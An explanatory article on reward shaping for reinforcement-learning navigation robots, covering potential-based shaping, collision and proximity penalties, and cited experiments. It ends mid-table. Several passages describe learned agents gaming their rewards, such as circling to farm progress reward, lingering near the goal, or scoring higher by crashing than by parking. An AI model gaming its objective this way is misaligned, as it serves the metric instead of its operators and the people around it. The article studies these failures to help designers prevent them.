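# Reward shaping for navigation robots: collision and energy penalties, proxy objectives and profit

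## How a navigation agent learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use this method to train robots to navigate corridors, crowds and streets. They usually write the reward by hand as a sum of terms: a bonus for reaching the goal, some credit for getting closer, a penalty for hitting things, and sometimes a penalty for using energy. Reward shaping means adding terms to speed up learning, whether or not what they measure matters in itself. All the terms stand in for what the robot's operator and the people around it care about, and a robot can score well on them while losing money or hurting someone.

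In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) simulate a sidewalk delivery robot, the wheeled Segway E1, which is already in commercial use. It carries popcorn to customers across a 200 m by 200 m network of sidewalks with pedestrians, construction sites, bollards and mailboxes. They tested hand-written planners and networks that imitate human drivers. Other groups have used reinforcement learning on the same kind of robot. In *UrbanVerse*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a controller in simulated streets reconstructed from city-tour videos, then put it on a real delivery robot from Coco Robotics. The robot reached the goal in 77% of trials on short street routes, and it crossed 337 m of public space with two human interventions. In *SidewalkBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for camera-based sidewalk navigation, even the best model failed 0.68 times per 100 m, which at a constant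 rate would mean three or four failures on a 500 m delivery.

### States, actions, policies and returns

The field uses a small, fixed set of terms, and one system can illustrate most of them. In *RUMOR*, Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2024) trained a small wheeled robot to reach a goal among moving obstacles.

The state is the complete situation at one moment: where the robot is, how fast it is moving, where the goal is, and the position, size and velocity of everything the robot could hit. The robot never has access to all of this, only to an observation. In RUMOR, the observation consists of estimates from a laser scanner and from the turning of the wheels. These estimates contain errors and can miss people hidden behind other people. Liu and colleagues give the Coco robot's controller less information, only a camera image and the relative position of the goal, with no map.

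An action is what the robot does next. In RUMOR, an action is two numbers between 0 and 1, which the software converts into a forward speed and a turning rate that the motors can reach within the next 0.2 seconds. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network. During training, the network usually outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the software samples an action from it so that the robot tries actions it would otherwise never take.

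One run from start to finish is an episode. In RUMOR an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, when it collides, or after 500 steps (100 seconds). The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use 0.99. With that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. Their reward has no time penalty, so apart from the time limit, only the discount makes a quick trip worth more than a slow one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes with different starting points, goals and obstacles.

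### The training loop

Training repeats the same few steps, often for millions of moves. The current policy drives the robot through a batch of episodes, nearly always in simulation, and the software records each observation, action and reward. Next comes the question of which actions did better than expected. A raw return is a poor guide to this, because a robot that starts 2 m from the customer will tend to collect a good return however clumsily it drives. Most systems therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that normally follows from each state. The gap between what an action led to and what the critic had estimated is the advantage of that action. In its simplest form:

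advantage ≈ reward + γ × (estimate for the next state) − (estimate for the current state)

Suppose the critic's estimate is 8.00 before a step and 8.10 after it, and the reward for the step is 0.35. The advantage is 0.35 + 0.99 × 8.10 − 8.00, or about 0.37. Because the advantage is positive, the last stage of the loop adjusts the network to make this action a little more probable in similar situations. It makes actions with negative advantages less probable.

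Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, shows that the update uses only the reward's numerical value at each step, not its derivative. A designer can therefore write abrupt rules such as "−15 on contact" instead of a smooth formula. The same mathematics implies that the designer's preferences affect the update only through the reward. If spilling food doesn't change any reward, no update depends on whether the food spilled.

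Two versions of the loop dominate work on navigation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, PPO, which collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the policy in several passes over that batch, and then collects another. A clipping rule guards against destructively large updates by removing the incentive to move an action's probability too far from its value when the batch was collected, usually by more than about 20%.

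*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which stores old experience and keeps learning from it, so it needs fewer new trials. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness in choosing actions, which keeps the policy exploring.

### Why a reward on arrival alone is hard to learn from

The most obvious reward for a delivery robot is 1 at the customer's door and 0 everywhere else. This is a sparse reward. *Vision-Based Mobile Robotics Obstacle Avoidance With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wenzel, Schön and colleagues, 2021) defines a sparse reward as one that comes only at the final state, and contrasts it with a dense reward, which gives feedback in every state. A sparse reward is easy to write and leaves little room for misreading, but an untrained policy almost never earns it.

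In the plain update rule, without a critic, each action changes the network in proportion to the return that followed it. If no episode in the batch reached the door, every return is zero and so is the update. If an untrained robot reaches the door once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 100 episodes has about a 1% chance of containing a success, so about 99% of batches leave the network unchanged. Adding a critic does not help, since it too has only zeros to learn from. Longer routes make the problem worse because a random walk is less likely to reach a distant door.

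Even when the robot reaches its goal, a single reward at the end of a 500-step trip doesn't show which actions helped, so the wrong turn at step 40 gets the same credit as the recovery at step 60. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, where much of the value of a drive lies at its end and it is hard to tell which decisions, over minutes or hours, earned it. They think this delay is part of the reason designers add extra reward terms. They judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed clearly used shaping and another 2 arguably did. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) likewise says that sparse rewards are rare in practice because current algorithms struggle with infrequent signals.

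Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, list two remedies besides extra reward terms. One is curriculum learning, which starts with nearby goals and moves them away as the robot improves. The other starts training from a hand-written controller or from recorded runs. Designers can combine these with shaping. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, for example, increase the distance to the goal and the number of obstacles over the first 1,000 episodes, then train on 9,000 harder ones. Starting from existing behavior does not always help, though. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, tried to begin by imitating the people who filmed their training videos, found slightly worse final performance, and went back to training from scratch with a dense reward.

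### The RUMOR reward in full

The reward in RUMOR is short enough to set out whole, with every number.

| Situation at this step | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Robot is within 0.15 m of the goal | +15 |
| Robot collides | −15 |
| Any other step | 2.5 × metres gained toward the goal (negative if the robot moved away) |
| Any other step with an obstacle closer than 0.2 m | the progress reward, minus 0.1 × (0.2 − distance to the obstacle in metres) |

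The robot receives +15 for reaching the goal. The −15 for a collision is the largest penalty it can receive in a single step, and because a collision ends the episode, the robot also loses whatever it could have earned afterwards. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe the remaining terms as shaping, meant to accelerate training. The progress term rewards movement toward the goal, so an untrained robot gets useful feedback long before it first reaches a goal. A robot heading straight for the goal at the top speed of 0.7 m/s covers 0.14 m and earns 0.35 per step. Over a 6 m trip, the shortest in the main stage of training, these rewards add up to a little under 15 before discounting, about as much as the arrival bonus. The proximity term penalizes the robot for getting close to an obstacle, before any collision. This penalty is small, only 0.01 per step at a distance of 10 cm and never more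 than 0.02.

The rewards in the table don't depend on energy use or on how the robot arrives at the goal. An earlier version, in Martínez, Riazuelo and Montano's *Deep reinforcement learning oriented for real world dynamic scenarios* (2022), used the same four numbers but gave the bonus only if the robot had also slowed to below 0.2 m/s. Under the 2024 rule, a robot that drives through the goal at full speed receives the full 15.

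Many other navigation rewards have this structure. Wang and colleagues, writing in September 2026, give 5 for arrival and 0.5 per metre of progress. They subtract 5 for a collision and 0.01 at every step, with small penalties for driving backwards and for abrupt changes in turning. The policy they trained on this reward reached the goal in 19 of 20 trials on a real robot. *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (2025) uses +50 for arrival and −100 for leaving the permitted area, for robots including the Coco delivery robot. It also has terms at each step for tracking, leaving walkable ground and collisions.

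### True reward, shaping reward and proxy objective

Knox and colleagues split the reward that an agent receives into two parts. The true reward measures outcomes that the designer wants. The shaping reward is whatever the designer adds on top to guide learning. In RUMOR the arrival bonus and the collision penalty belong to the true reward, while the progress term is shaping: no customer pays for a robot that gets halfway. (One family of methods, potential-based shaping, adds such guidance in a form that under stated conditions leaves the best policy unchanged.)

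The line between shaping and true reward is not always this clear, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues count RUMOR's proximity penalty as shaping, a hint about how to avoid crashes. But a pedestrian may object to a robot that passes 10 cm from her leg, even if it never touches her, and a designer who agreed with her would count the same penalty as part of the true reward. A useful test is to ask whether anyone would still want the term if the robot already navigated perfectly. The answer depends on what the designer wants, so the formula alone is not enough to classify the term.

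The operator's goal may differ even from the true reward. In the model that Kim and colleagues built, a delivery earns its fee only if the robot arrives intact before the deadline. The contribution margin of the run is that fee minus the costs of electricity, repairs, refunds for late or spoiled food, injuries to pedestrians and damage to property. It excludes the price of the robot. The two outcome terms in RUMOR include no cargo, no prices and no deadline other than the cut-off at 100 seconds. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot that turns too sharply and spills the food. The usual navigation measures count this trip as a success, even though the operator refunds the meal.

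A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the outcome that matters. The shaped reward in RUMOR is a proxy, and for a delivery company, the true reward inside it is one too. Removing every shaping term would close the gap between the shaped reward and the true reward, but the true reward would still measure whether the robot arrives without a crash, not whether the delivery makes money.

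Chiang and colleagues' navigation project is an early example of handling the first gap openly. They use "proxy" more narrowly, for the shaped reward alone, and distinguish it from what they call the true objective, which for point-to-point trips is whether the robot reached the goal. Their shaped reward has six terms, covering time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and arrival. An automated search tries many settings of the weights that multiply these terms before they are added together. It trains a separate policy with each setting and keeps the setting whose policy reaches the goal most often, regardless of that policy's score on the shaped reward.

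## Rewards for progress, and when they leave the best policy unchanged

Chiang and colleagues guarded against problems with their shaped reward by trying many versions of it. A designer can also give the extra reward a form that, under known conditions, cannot change which policy is best. The usual progress term is close to that form, but small departures from it can give too high a score to a robot that never arrives or one that crashes.

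### Driving in circles for reward

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 2.5 for every metre it moves toward the customer and loses nothing for moving away. It can earn 2.5 by driving 1 m forward, then drive back and repeat. At RUMOR's top speed of 0.7 m/s, ignoring the time spent turning, it can make 35 of these round trips in a 100-second run, for a total reward of 87.5. Delivering to a customer 20 m away would earn only 65: 50 for progress and 15 for arriving. Without a time limit, the robot could earn unlimited reward this way without ever delivering anything.

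Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle that had to keep its balance and ride to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016) reports in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the bicycle circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 m. On a circle of that size, the agent collected reward for the half of each lap that brought the bicycle 40 to 100 m closer to the goal, and received no penalty for the half that took it away again.

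Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100, where every step gives a reward of -1. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction raises the reward for a forward step to +2, while a backward step still gives -1. Going forward and back gives a total of +1, so an agent that repeats it long enough collects more than the 100 at the goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes the same problem in a soccer robot. The robot received extra reward for getting the ball, so it vibrated against the ball and never tried to score.

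RUMOR's progress term avoids the loop because it subtracts 2.5 for every metre the robot moves away. Parr's general rule for the case without discounting is that the extra reward must add up to zero around any closed loop. A designer can guarantee this by giving every position a score and adding the change in score to the reward at each step, because the changes cancel when the robot returns to where it started. Klassen gives the positions in his chain scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gives +2, but a step back now gives −4, so the loop totals −2, the same as two steps gave before he added any bonus.

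### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer picks a function Φ (phi), the potential, which assigns a number to every state. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the true reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Any policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and the reverse holds too. The theorem does not require Φ to be a sensible guide. A bad choice can slow learning, but the best policy stays the same.

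The proof for a single run is short. Over three steps, the discounted additions to the return are:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first part of each line cancels the second part of the next. This cancelling, known as telescoping, works for any number of steps N and leaves

added return = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first part shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The robot cannot choose where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. That is useful because training rarely finds the best policy. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 2 points short under the true reward.

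Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy the best one, "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. As Parr explains it, every shaping term that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some task, though not necessarily in the task at hand. For example, a small penalty per step is not potential-based, but it leaves the best policy unchanged if the robot should reach the door as fast as possible and every run ends there. The converse matters when a designer cannot check the effect of a term on every street. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

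The theorem requires that Φ depend only on the state and that the γ in the formula match the one used in training. Klassen adds that if γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state after which there is no more reward. Otherwise, returns can grow without limit and there may be no best policy.

RUMOR does not quite meet these conditions. Its progress term is the change in Φ = −2.5 × distance to the goal, but Martinez-Baselga and colleagues leave out the factor γ, a shortcut that Parr says practitioners sometimes take. With their γ of 0.99, the RUMOR term at each step is lower than the theorem's term by 0.025 for every metre left to the goal, which comes to 0.5 at 20 m. The difference acts as a time penalty that grows with distance from the goal. This may suit Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, who want short trips, but the theorem no longer covers the reward.

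### What happens when a run ends

A delivery ends after a finite number of steps, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. It depends on where the robot stops, which its actions influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two endings. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, entering the first brings 990 and entering the second about 110, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no true reward.

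His remedy is to set Φ to zero in whatever state a run ends. The last step then cancels the potential the robot has built up, so the added return is again −Φ(s₀). Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that fails because the same imbalance can arise one step before the end. The zero-potential rule applies to every kind of ending, including a time limit. If a run times out at a street corner, the corner's potential is zero for that run but can keep its usual value in runs that pass through it.

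We can use RUMOR's numbers to work out what this changes for a robot travelling to a hypothetical customer 20 m away in a straight line. We ignore discounting, the small proximity penalty and the last few centimetres before the goal.

| Run | Arrival and collision terms only | With RUMOR's progress term | With Φ = −2.5 × distance, and Φ = 0 at every ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrives | +15 | +65 | +65 |
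| Crashes after 10 m | −15 | +10 | +35 |
| Never leaves | 0 | 0 | +50 |

With only the arrival and collision terms, staying parked scores higher than crashing. RUMOR's progress term reverses that order for a robot that crashes after 10 m of progress, because it earns 25 on the way and loses only 15 in the crash. Any crash after more than 6 m of progress scores higher than staying parked. Discounting at 0.99 makes little difference. At full speed the robot needs about 71 steps to cover 10 m, and the discounted return is about +10.5.

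In the last column, every run gains the same 50, so parking again scores higher than crashing. The robot that crashes gets 25 for its progress and another 25 on the final step, when the potential jumps from −25 to 0. The parked robot gets all 50 at the time limit, when its potential jumps from −50 to 0.

Arriving ranks first in all three columns, so RUMOR's reward does not train a robot to crash when it could arrive. The ranking of the two failures matters when arrival is unlikely. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note that some of their simulated crowds trap the robot, making a collision unavoidable. If a robot had no chance of arriving, their reward would favour setting out and crashing over staying put.

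### Lingering near the goal

A different problem arises when the robot receives a reward at every step just for being in a good state. Reaching the goal ends the run and stops these rewards, so the robot may collect more reward by waiting beside the goal.

Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, had to deal with an incentive to delay reaching the goal in a two-wheeled robot that uses propellers to help it climb steps. Their reward function gives points for staying upright and for useful thrust, and a robot that made no progress still received about 9 points per time step. A run lasts at most 600 time steps, or 12 seconds. Suppose the robot could reach the goal at time step 200 and receive a fixed bonus of 1,000 points. If it waited for the remaining 400 time steps, it would receive about 3,600 more points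 and could still collect the bonus at the end.

Li and colleagues therefore give a reward of 1,000 + 9 × (600 − t) for arriving at step t. Arriving at step 200 now earns 4,600, the same as waiting and arriving at the end. They also penalize stalling near the target. They call the added reward an approximate offset because it ignores discounting and because 9 per step is only what they observed in robots that were not progressing. The finished robot climbed two 6 cm steps in 8 of 10 real trials, but this result came from the whole design, not from this bonus alone.

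Potential-based shaping is another way to remove the incentive to wait. If the posture score were a potential, the robot would earn reward for becoming more upright and, without discounting, nothing for staying upright. This works if the score is only meant to guide the robot in climbing. If the designer wants the robot upright for its own sake, the per-step posture reward is part of the true reward, and the arrival bonus has to make up for the posture reward the robot loses by finishing.

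### Progress into a dead end

Most progress terms use the straight-line distance to the goal. Suppose the customer lives behind the closed end of an 8 m alley. On RUMOR's scale, the robot earns 20 for driving in and loses 20 for driving back out, before it can start on the real route. The gain and loss cancel over a completed trip. But at the closed end, the robot loses reward at first whichever way it drives, and if the run times out there, it keeps the 20, which is more than the arrival bonus.

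Robohub's *reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* describes a similar problem with a robot arm that has to put a ring on a peg. Penalizing the distance from the ring to the bottom of the peg produced unwanted behavior, because the direct path leads to the side of the peg and the ring has to go up and over the top.

Larger penalties for moving away make the trap worse. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Incremental Environment Complexity for Reinforcement Learning*, Chaffre, Moras and colleagues (2020) trained a wheeled robot with a reward of 500 for arrival, −550 for a collision, and a positive reward proportional to any progress. Each step without progress loses 10, however small the retreat. Before discounting, 50 steps of backing out of an alley cancel the reward for arrival. A robot that stands still for all 500 steps of a run loses 5,000, about nine times the collision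 penalty. Chaffre and colleagues acknowledge that their shaping may change the best policy. They also saw the progress reward outweigh the collision penalty. The robot drove at the target despite an obstacle in plain view until they reduced the progress reward by a factor that depends on speed. Their best policy reached the target in 47% of real trials.

Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, use a gentler rule for a four-legged robot that receives a series of goals. The robot earns progress reward only when it gets closer to the current goal than ever before. Moving back and forth therefore earns nothing after the first approach, and backing out of an alley isn't penalized. The total progress reward for each goal cannot exceed the starting distance times the reward's weight. But the robot keeps this reward if it crashes, so crashing halfway can still score higher than staying still.

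Liang and colleagues add a penalty for revisiting places the robot has already explored. This creates a new conflict, because the next goal may lie back the way the robot came. So they keep a separate record of visited places for each goal and give the robot separate forms of memory for exploring and for retracing its steps. In simulation, the robot completed 79% of five-goal series with paths of 4 to 15 m per goal and ran out of time on 10%. With paths of up to 20 m, it completed 65% and ran out of time on 20%. Liang and colleagues attribute the timeouts mainly to poor routes, chosen when the robot could see only part of its surroundings.

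A better potential would measure distance along the walkable route. Only the reward calculation needs the full map, which the simulator has even when the robot does not. Driving into the alley would then increase the distance and lower the reward from the first metre. In the extreme case, Φ is the best return the robot can expect from each state. Every correct step then has an expected reward of exactly zero and every mistake has a lower one, so in principle the robot only has to look one step ahead.

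### Does the guarantee help when training is imperfect?

The theorem concerns the best policy, and training may never find it. The advantage formula from the previous section shows where shaping can make a difference. Write V for the critic's estimates under the true reward R. A critic that has learned the shaped reward perfectly estimates V − Φ instead, and the advantage of a step becomes

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

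Every Φ cancels, so potential-based shaping affects the policy only while the critic is still wrong, which it always is at the start. Similarly, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for methods that learn a value for each action in each state, adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as starting those values at Φ and using no shaping.

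An agent's initial value estimates strongly affect how quickly it learns with potential-based shaping. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent on a 25 by 25 grid the ideal potential, which is the best achievable return from each square. The agent learned quickly when all its estimates started at 0, but when they started at −1 or +1, it had still not found the best route after 100,000 steps.

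They also show that small steps can earn shaping rewards with the wrong sign. If the designer puts the missing γ back into RUMOR's reward and uses Φ = −2.5 × distance to the goal, a robot 20 m from the goal earns 0.5 per step for standing still, about 0.85 for driving toward the goal at full speed, and about 0.15 for driving directly away. If the critic's estimates are all zero, that 0.15 is a positive advantage, and the update makes driving away more probable. Basing Φ on the distance already covered does not solve the problem. With Φ = 2.5 × metres covered, every step forward after about 14 m earns a negative shaping reward, even at top speed. These errors cancel over a full run, but an untrained critic's estimates do not reflect that.

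Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to Φ everywhere except at endings. The constant doesn't change the ranking of states, but it shifts every intermediate reward, so a designer can match it to the initial estimates and the ordinary reward per step. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, only agents with the matching constant found the best route within 250,000 steps. With a penalty of 1 per step, agents with the matching constant learned either very quickly or not at all. The constant had made Φ strongly negative, so the jump to zero at the end of a run gave a large reward wherever the run ended. Some agents kept returning to the spot where the time limit had stopped an earlier run. The parked robot in the 20 m example also receives its 50 this way, as a single reward at the time limit.

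The same pattern appeared in two small control tasks with neural networks. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole, and Müller and Kudenko used the pole's angle as the potential. With a constant of zero or above, which leaves the reward per step unchanged or lowers it, the shaped agents learned faster and better than unshaped ones. They hardly learned at all with a constant below zero, which raises the reward per step. In the second task, a car had to rock its way out of a valley, and only two of the constants tested solved the task reliably. In theory, the constant should not affect which policy is best, but that guarantee did not ensure that these agents would learn.

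*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential Φ, so nobody has to design Φ by hand. This sped up training on Atari video games.

The closest test to robot navigation is *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023), which compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to changes in their weights, which made them easier to tune. The 20 m route illustrates a possible reason. In RUMOR's version, doubling the progress weight to 5 per metre raises the return of the halfway crash from +10 to +35, while parking stays at 0. In the potential-based version, arriving, parking and crashing then return 115, 100 and 85, in the same order and with the same gaps as before.

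## Penalties for collisions and near misses

A collision penalty is meant to change which policy is best, whereas designers use potential-based terms because they leave the best policy unchanged. Without a collision penalty, the highest-scoring route may brush past a pedestrian's legs to save a few seconds. According to the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), every work it covers rewards arrival and penalizes both collisions and coming uncomfortably close to people. Designs differ in what triggers these penalties and how large they are.

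### A single penalty for contact

The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount C when the robot touches something, and usually ends the run:

r = −C on contact, and 0 otherwise

A penalty given only for collisions is zero whether the robot passes an obstacle at 1 cm or at 1 m. Botteghi, Sirmacek and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Reward Shaping for Mobile Robot Navigation* that a robot trained this way learns where obstacles are only by crashing into them. Even a fully trained robot has no reason to keep its distance. If every step is also penalized, the best route is the shortest one, which passes as close to an obstacle as possible without hitting it.

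In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) measured this effect on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target past two pillars. The arm could not sense the pillars, but they stood in nearly the same place in every run, so it could learn to go around them. With only a contact penalty and a small penalty per step, the arm learned to pass the pillars with an average gap of 9.6 mm and reached the target without contact in 92.5% of trials. That rate fell to 69% when Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 35 mm, and to 33% at 40 mm. A sidewalk robot that misjudges the width of a pram could fail in the same way.

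Ending the run after a collision adds to the penalty, but it also gives the robot little practice in the places where it crashes most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, let a simulated robot carry on after its first collision and reset it only after the second. Each collision still carried a penalty of 10, equal to the reward for reaching the goal, and the critic treated each one as the end of the run, so later rewards could not offset the penalty. After the same amount of training, the robot reached its goal without colliding in 80% of tests in an unfamiliar environment, compared with 74% for training with a reset after every collision.

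A collision penalty may not be enough on a real robot. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a robot that searches for objects by camera. The version trained in one stage with collision penalties succeeded in 1 of 15 real trials and oscillated near obstacles. Two-stage training raised this to 4 of 15, still without giving the policy predictions of upcoming collisions.

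### Penalties that grow as an obstacle nears

To make the robot keep its distance, the designer can start the penalty before contact:

r = −k × (safe distance − actual distance), whenever the robot is inside the safe distance

RUMOR's proximity term has this form, with a safe distance of 0.2 m. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses the same form and applies it only to people. Its proximity penalty is at most 0.025 per quarter-second step, while the penalty for hitting a person is 0.5. A robot that travels almost in contact with someone for five seconds therefore loses about as much reward as one that hits them.

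Hao used a steeper version for the robot arm. The penalty starts 80 mm from the pillar and grows with the square of the intrusion, reaching 1.5 per step at the surface. At a gap of 40 mm it is already 0.375, almost twice the original contact penalty of 0.2. To test whether a larger contact penalty would have worked as well, Hao retrained the arm with contact penalties of 5 and 10 and no proximity term.

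| Reward | Policies trained | Average smallest gap | Safe arrivals, 30 mm pillars (as in training) | Safe arrivals, 40 mm pillars | Safe arrivals, 55 mm pillars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Contact penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact penalty 0.2 plus proximity penalty | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

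Multiplying the contact penalty by 25 hardly changed the gap. Multiplying it by 50 cut collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% to 1.0% of trials, but only 2 of the 10 policies still succeeded at least half the time with the widest pillars, compared with all 30 policies trained with the proximity penalty. Hao does not rule out that an even larger contact penalty would work, though it might outweigh the reward for reaching the target.

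The proximity term kept the arm further from the pillar, but it also made the arm's path about 19% longer. At the end of training, the arm reached the target in 93.5% of tests, compared with 99.0% without the term. The arm also does not move further away from a wider pillar, because it cannot sense the difference in width.

Hao notes that this penalty is not potential-based and changes the best policy by design. The arm loses reward for every step it spends close to a pillar and does not regain that reward when it leaves.

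Botteghi and colleagues gave a wheeled robot a similar signal, based on a map that the robot built during training and did not need afterward. The penalty increased with the number of nearby occupied squares on the map and with the map's reliability. Training took 36.9% fewer steps than with a reward that penalized only crashes and distance from the goal. Performance in two unfamiliar simulated environments improved by 23% and 45%, with the larger gain in the more cluttered one.

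### Time to collision

A distance penalty treats a robot racing toward a pedestrian the same as one moving away at the same distance. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, add a penalty based on how soon contact could happen:

time to collision = gap ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

A robot and a pedestrian 1 m apart will collide in half a second if the gap is closing at 2 m/s, and in five seconds if it is closing at 0.2 m/s. The penalty applies only when the time to collision is below 2.5 seconds, so the robot loses 1.2 points per second in the first case and nothing in the second. For comparison, it earns 0.5 points for each metre of progress and 50 for arriving.

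The formula is cautious because it treats everyone who is getting closer as if they were heading straight for the robot, including people who will cross its path well ahead of it. When Malmir and colleagues retrained their policy without the time-to-collision feature, its success rate fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. They had used the feature both as an input to the policy and in the reward, so the penalty alone may not account for the whole difference.

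### Personal space

A margin of 20 cm may prevent a collision, but most people would be uncomfortable with a robot that close. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) bases its penalty on proxemics, Hall's theory of the distances people keep from one another. The method surrounds each simulated pedestrian with a cost that combines four zones, from intimate to public. With the paper's settings, the cost around one person is about 0.41 at half a metre, 0.22 at 1 m and 0.06 at 2 m. Costs from several people add up, which discourages the robot from cutting through a group. At each moment, the software averages the cost over the robot's surroundings, weighting the closest area most heavily, to get a single number C.

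The reward is −15 times the change in C since the previous step. Soualhi and colleagues report that it improved measures of social behavior in simulation, while navigation performance remained competitive with that of other rewards.

Apart from the missing discount factor, this is potential-based shaping, so it should make learning easier but do little to change which route is best. Soualhi and colleagues say they use it only for shaping. A robot that cuts through a group loses reward on the way in and gets it back on the way out. A designer who considers the intrusion itself a harm would need to subtract a penalty based on C at every step, as Hao does for closeness to a pillar.

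### Contact force and impact speed

Some collisions are much worse than others, and the simplest way to reflect this in the penalty is to use two levels. *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024) sets the collision penalty at 150 if the robot is moving at or above a set safe speed, and at 50 if it is slower. Braking to below the safe speed therefore reduces the penalty even when the robot can no longer avoid the impact.

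Liang and colleagues use the force on the body of their four-legged robot:

r = −λ × (force − tolerance)ᵖ, whenever the force exceeds the tolerance

Here λ is the weight, and p is at least 1. With p = 2, doubling the excess force makes the penalty four times as large. The tolerance lets the robot brush against something without a penalty, which is useful in a narrow passage. But a force that is harmless against a wall could knock over a child, and the formula penalizes both contacts equally. The simulator also treats obstacles as fixed, so the robot does not learn what happens when it pushes a chair. Liang and colleagues report that the real robot succeeded in 86% of 36 trials, but that contact with movable objects sometimes led to failures.

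### Reward values and results since 2017

Malmir and colleagues trace the research on crowds back to CADRL (2017), which learned to estimate the value of a situation by considering the robot and one pedestrian at a time. Long and colleagues (2018) trained many robots together, rewarding them for progress and arrival and penalizing collisions. From 2019, systems such as SARL used attention, which lets a neural network learn how much weight to give each person nearby. Later systems also predicted where people were going, or learned to ignore those who didn't matter to the current decision.

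The networks changed much more than the rewards. *DenseCAvoid* (2020) used the same progress weight as RUMOR, 2.5 per metre. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) still describes a reward with just three parts: arrival, collision and coming within 0.2 m of a person. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xiong, Chen and colleagues trained a car-like robot to escape tight spaces and distinguished minor collisions from crashes.

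| System | Arrival | Collision | Penalty before contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DenseCAvoid* (2020) | +20 | −20 | when too close to an obstacle |
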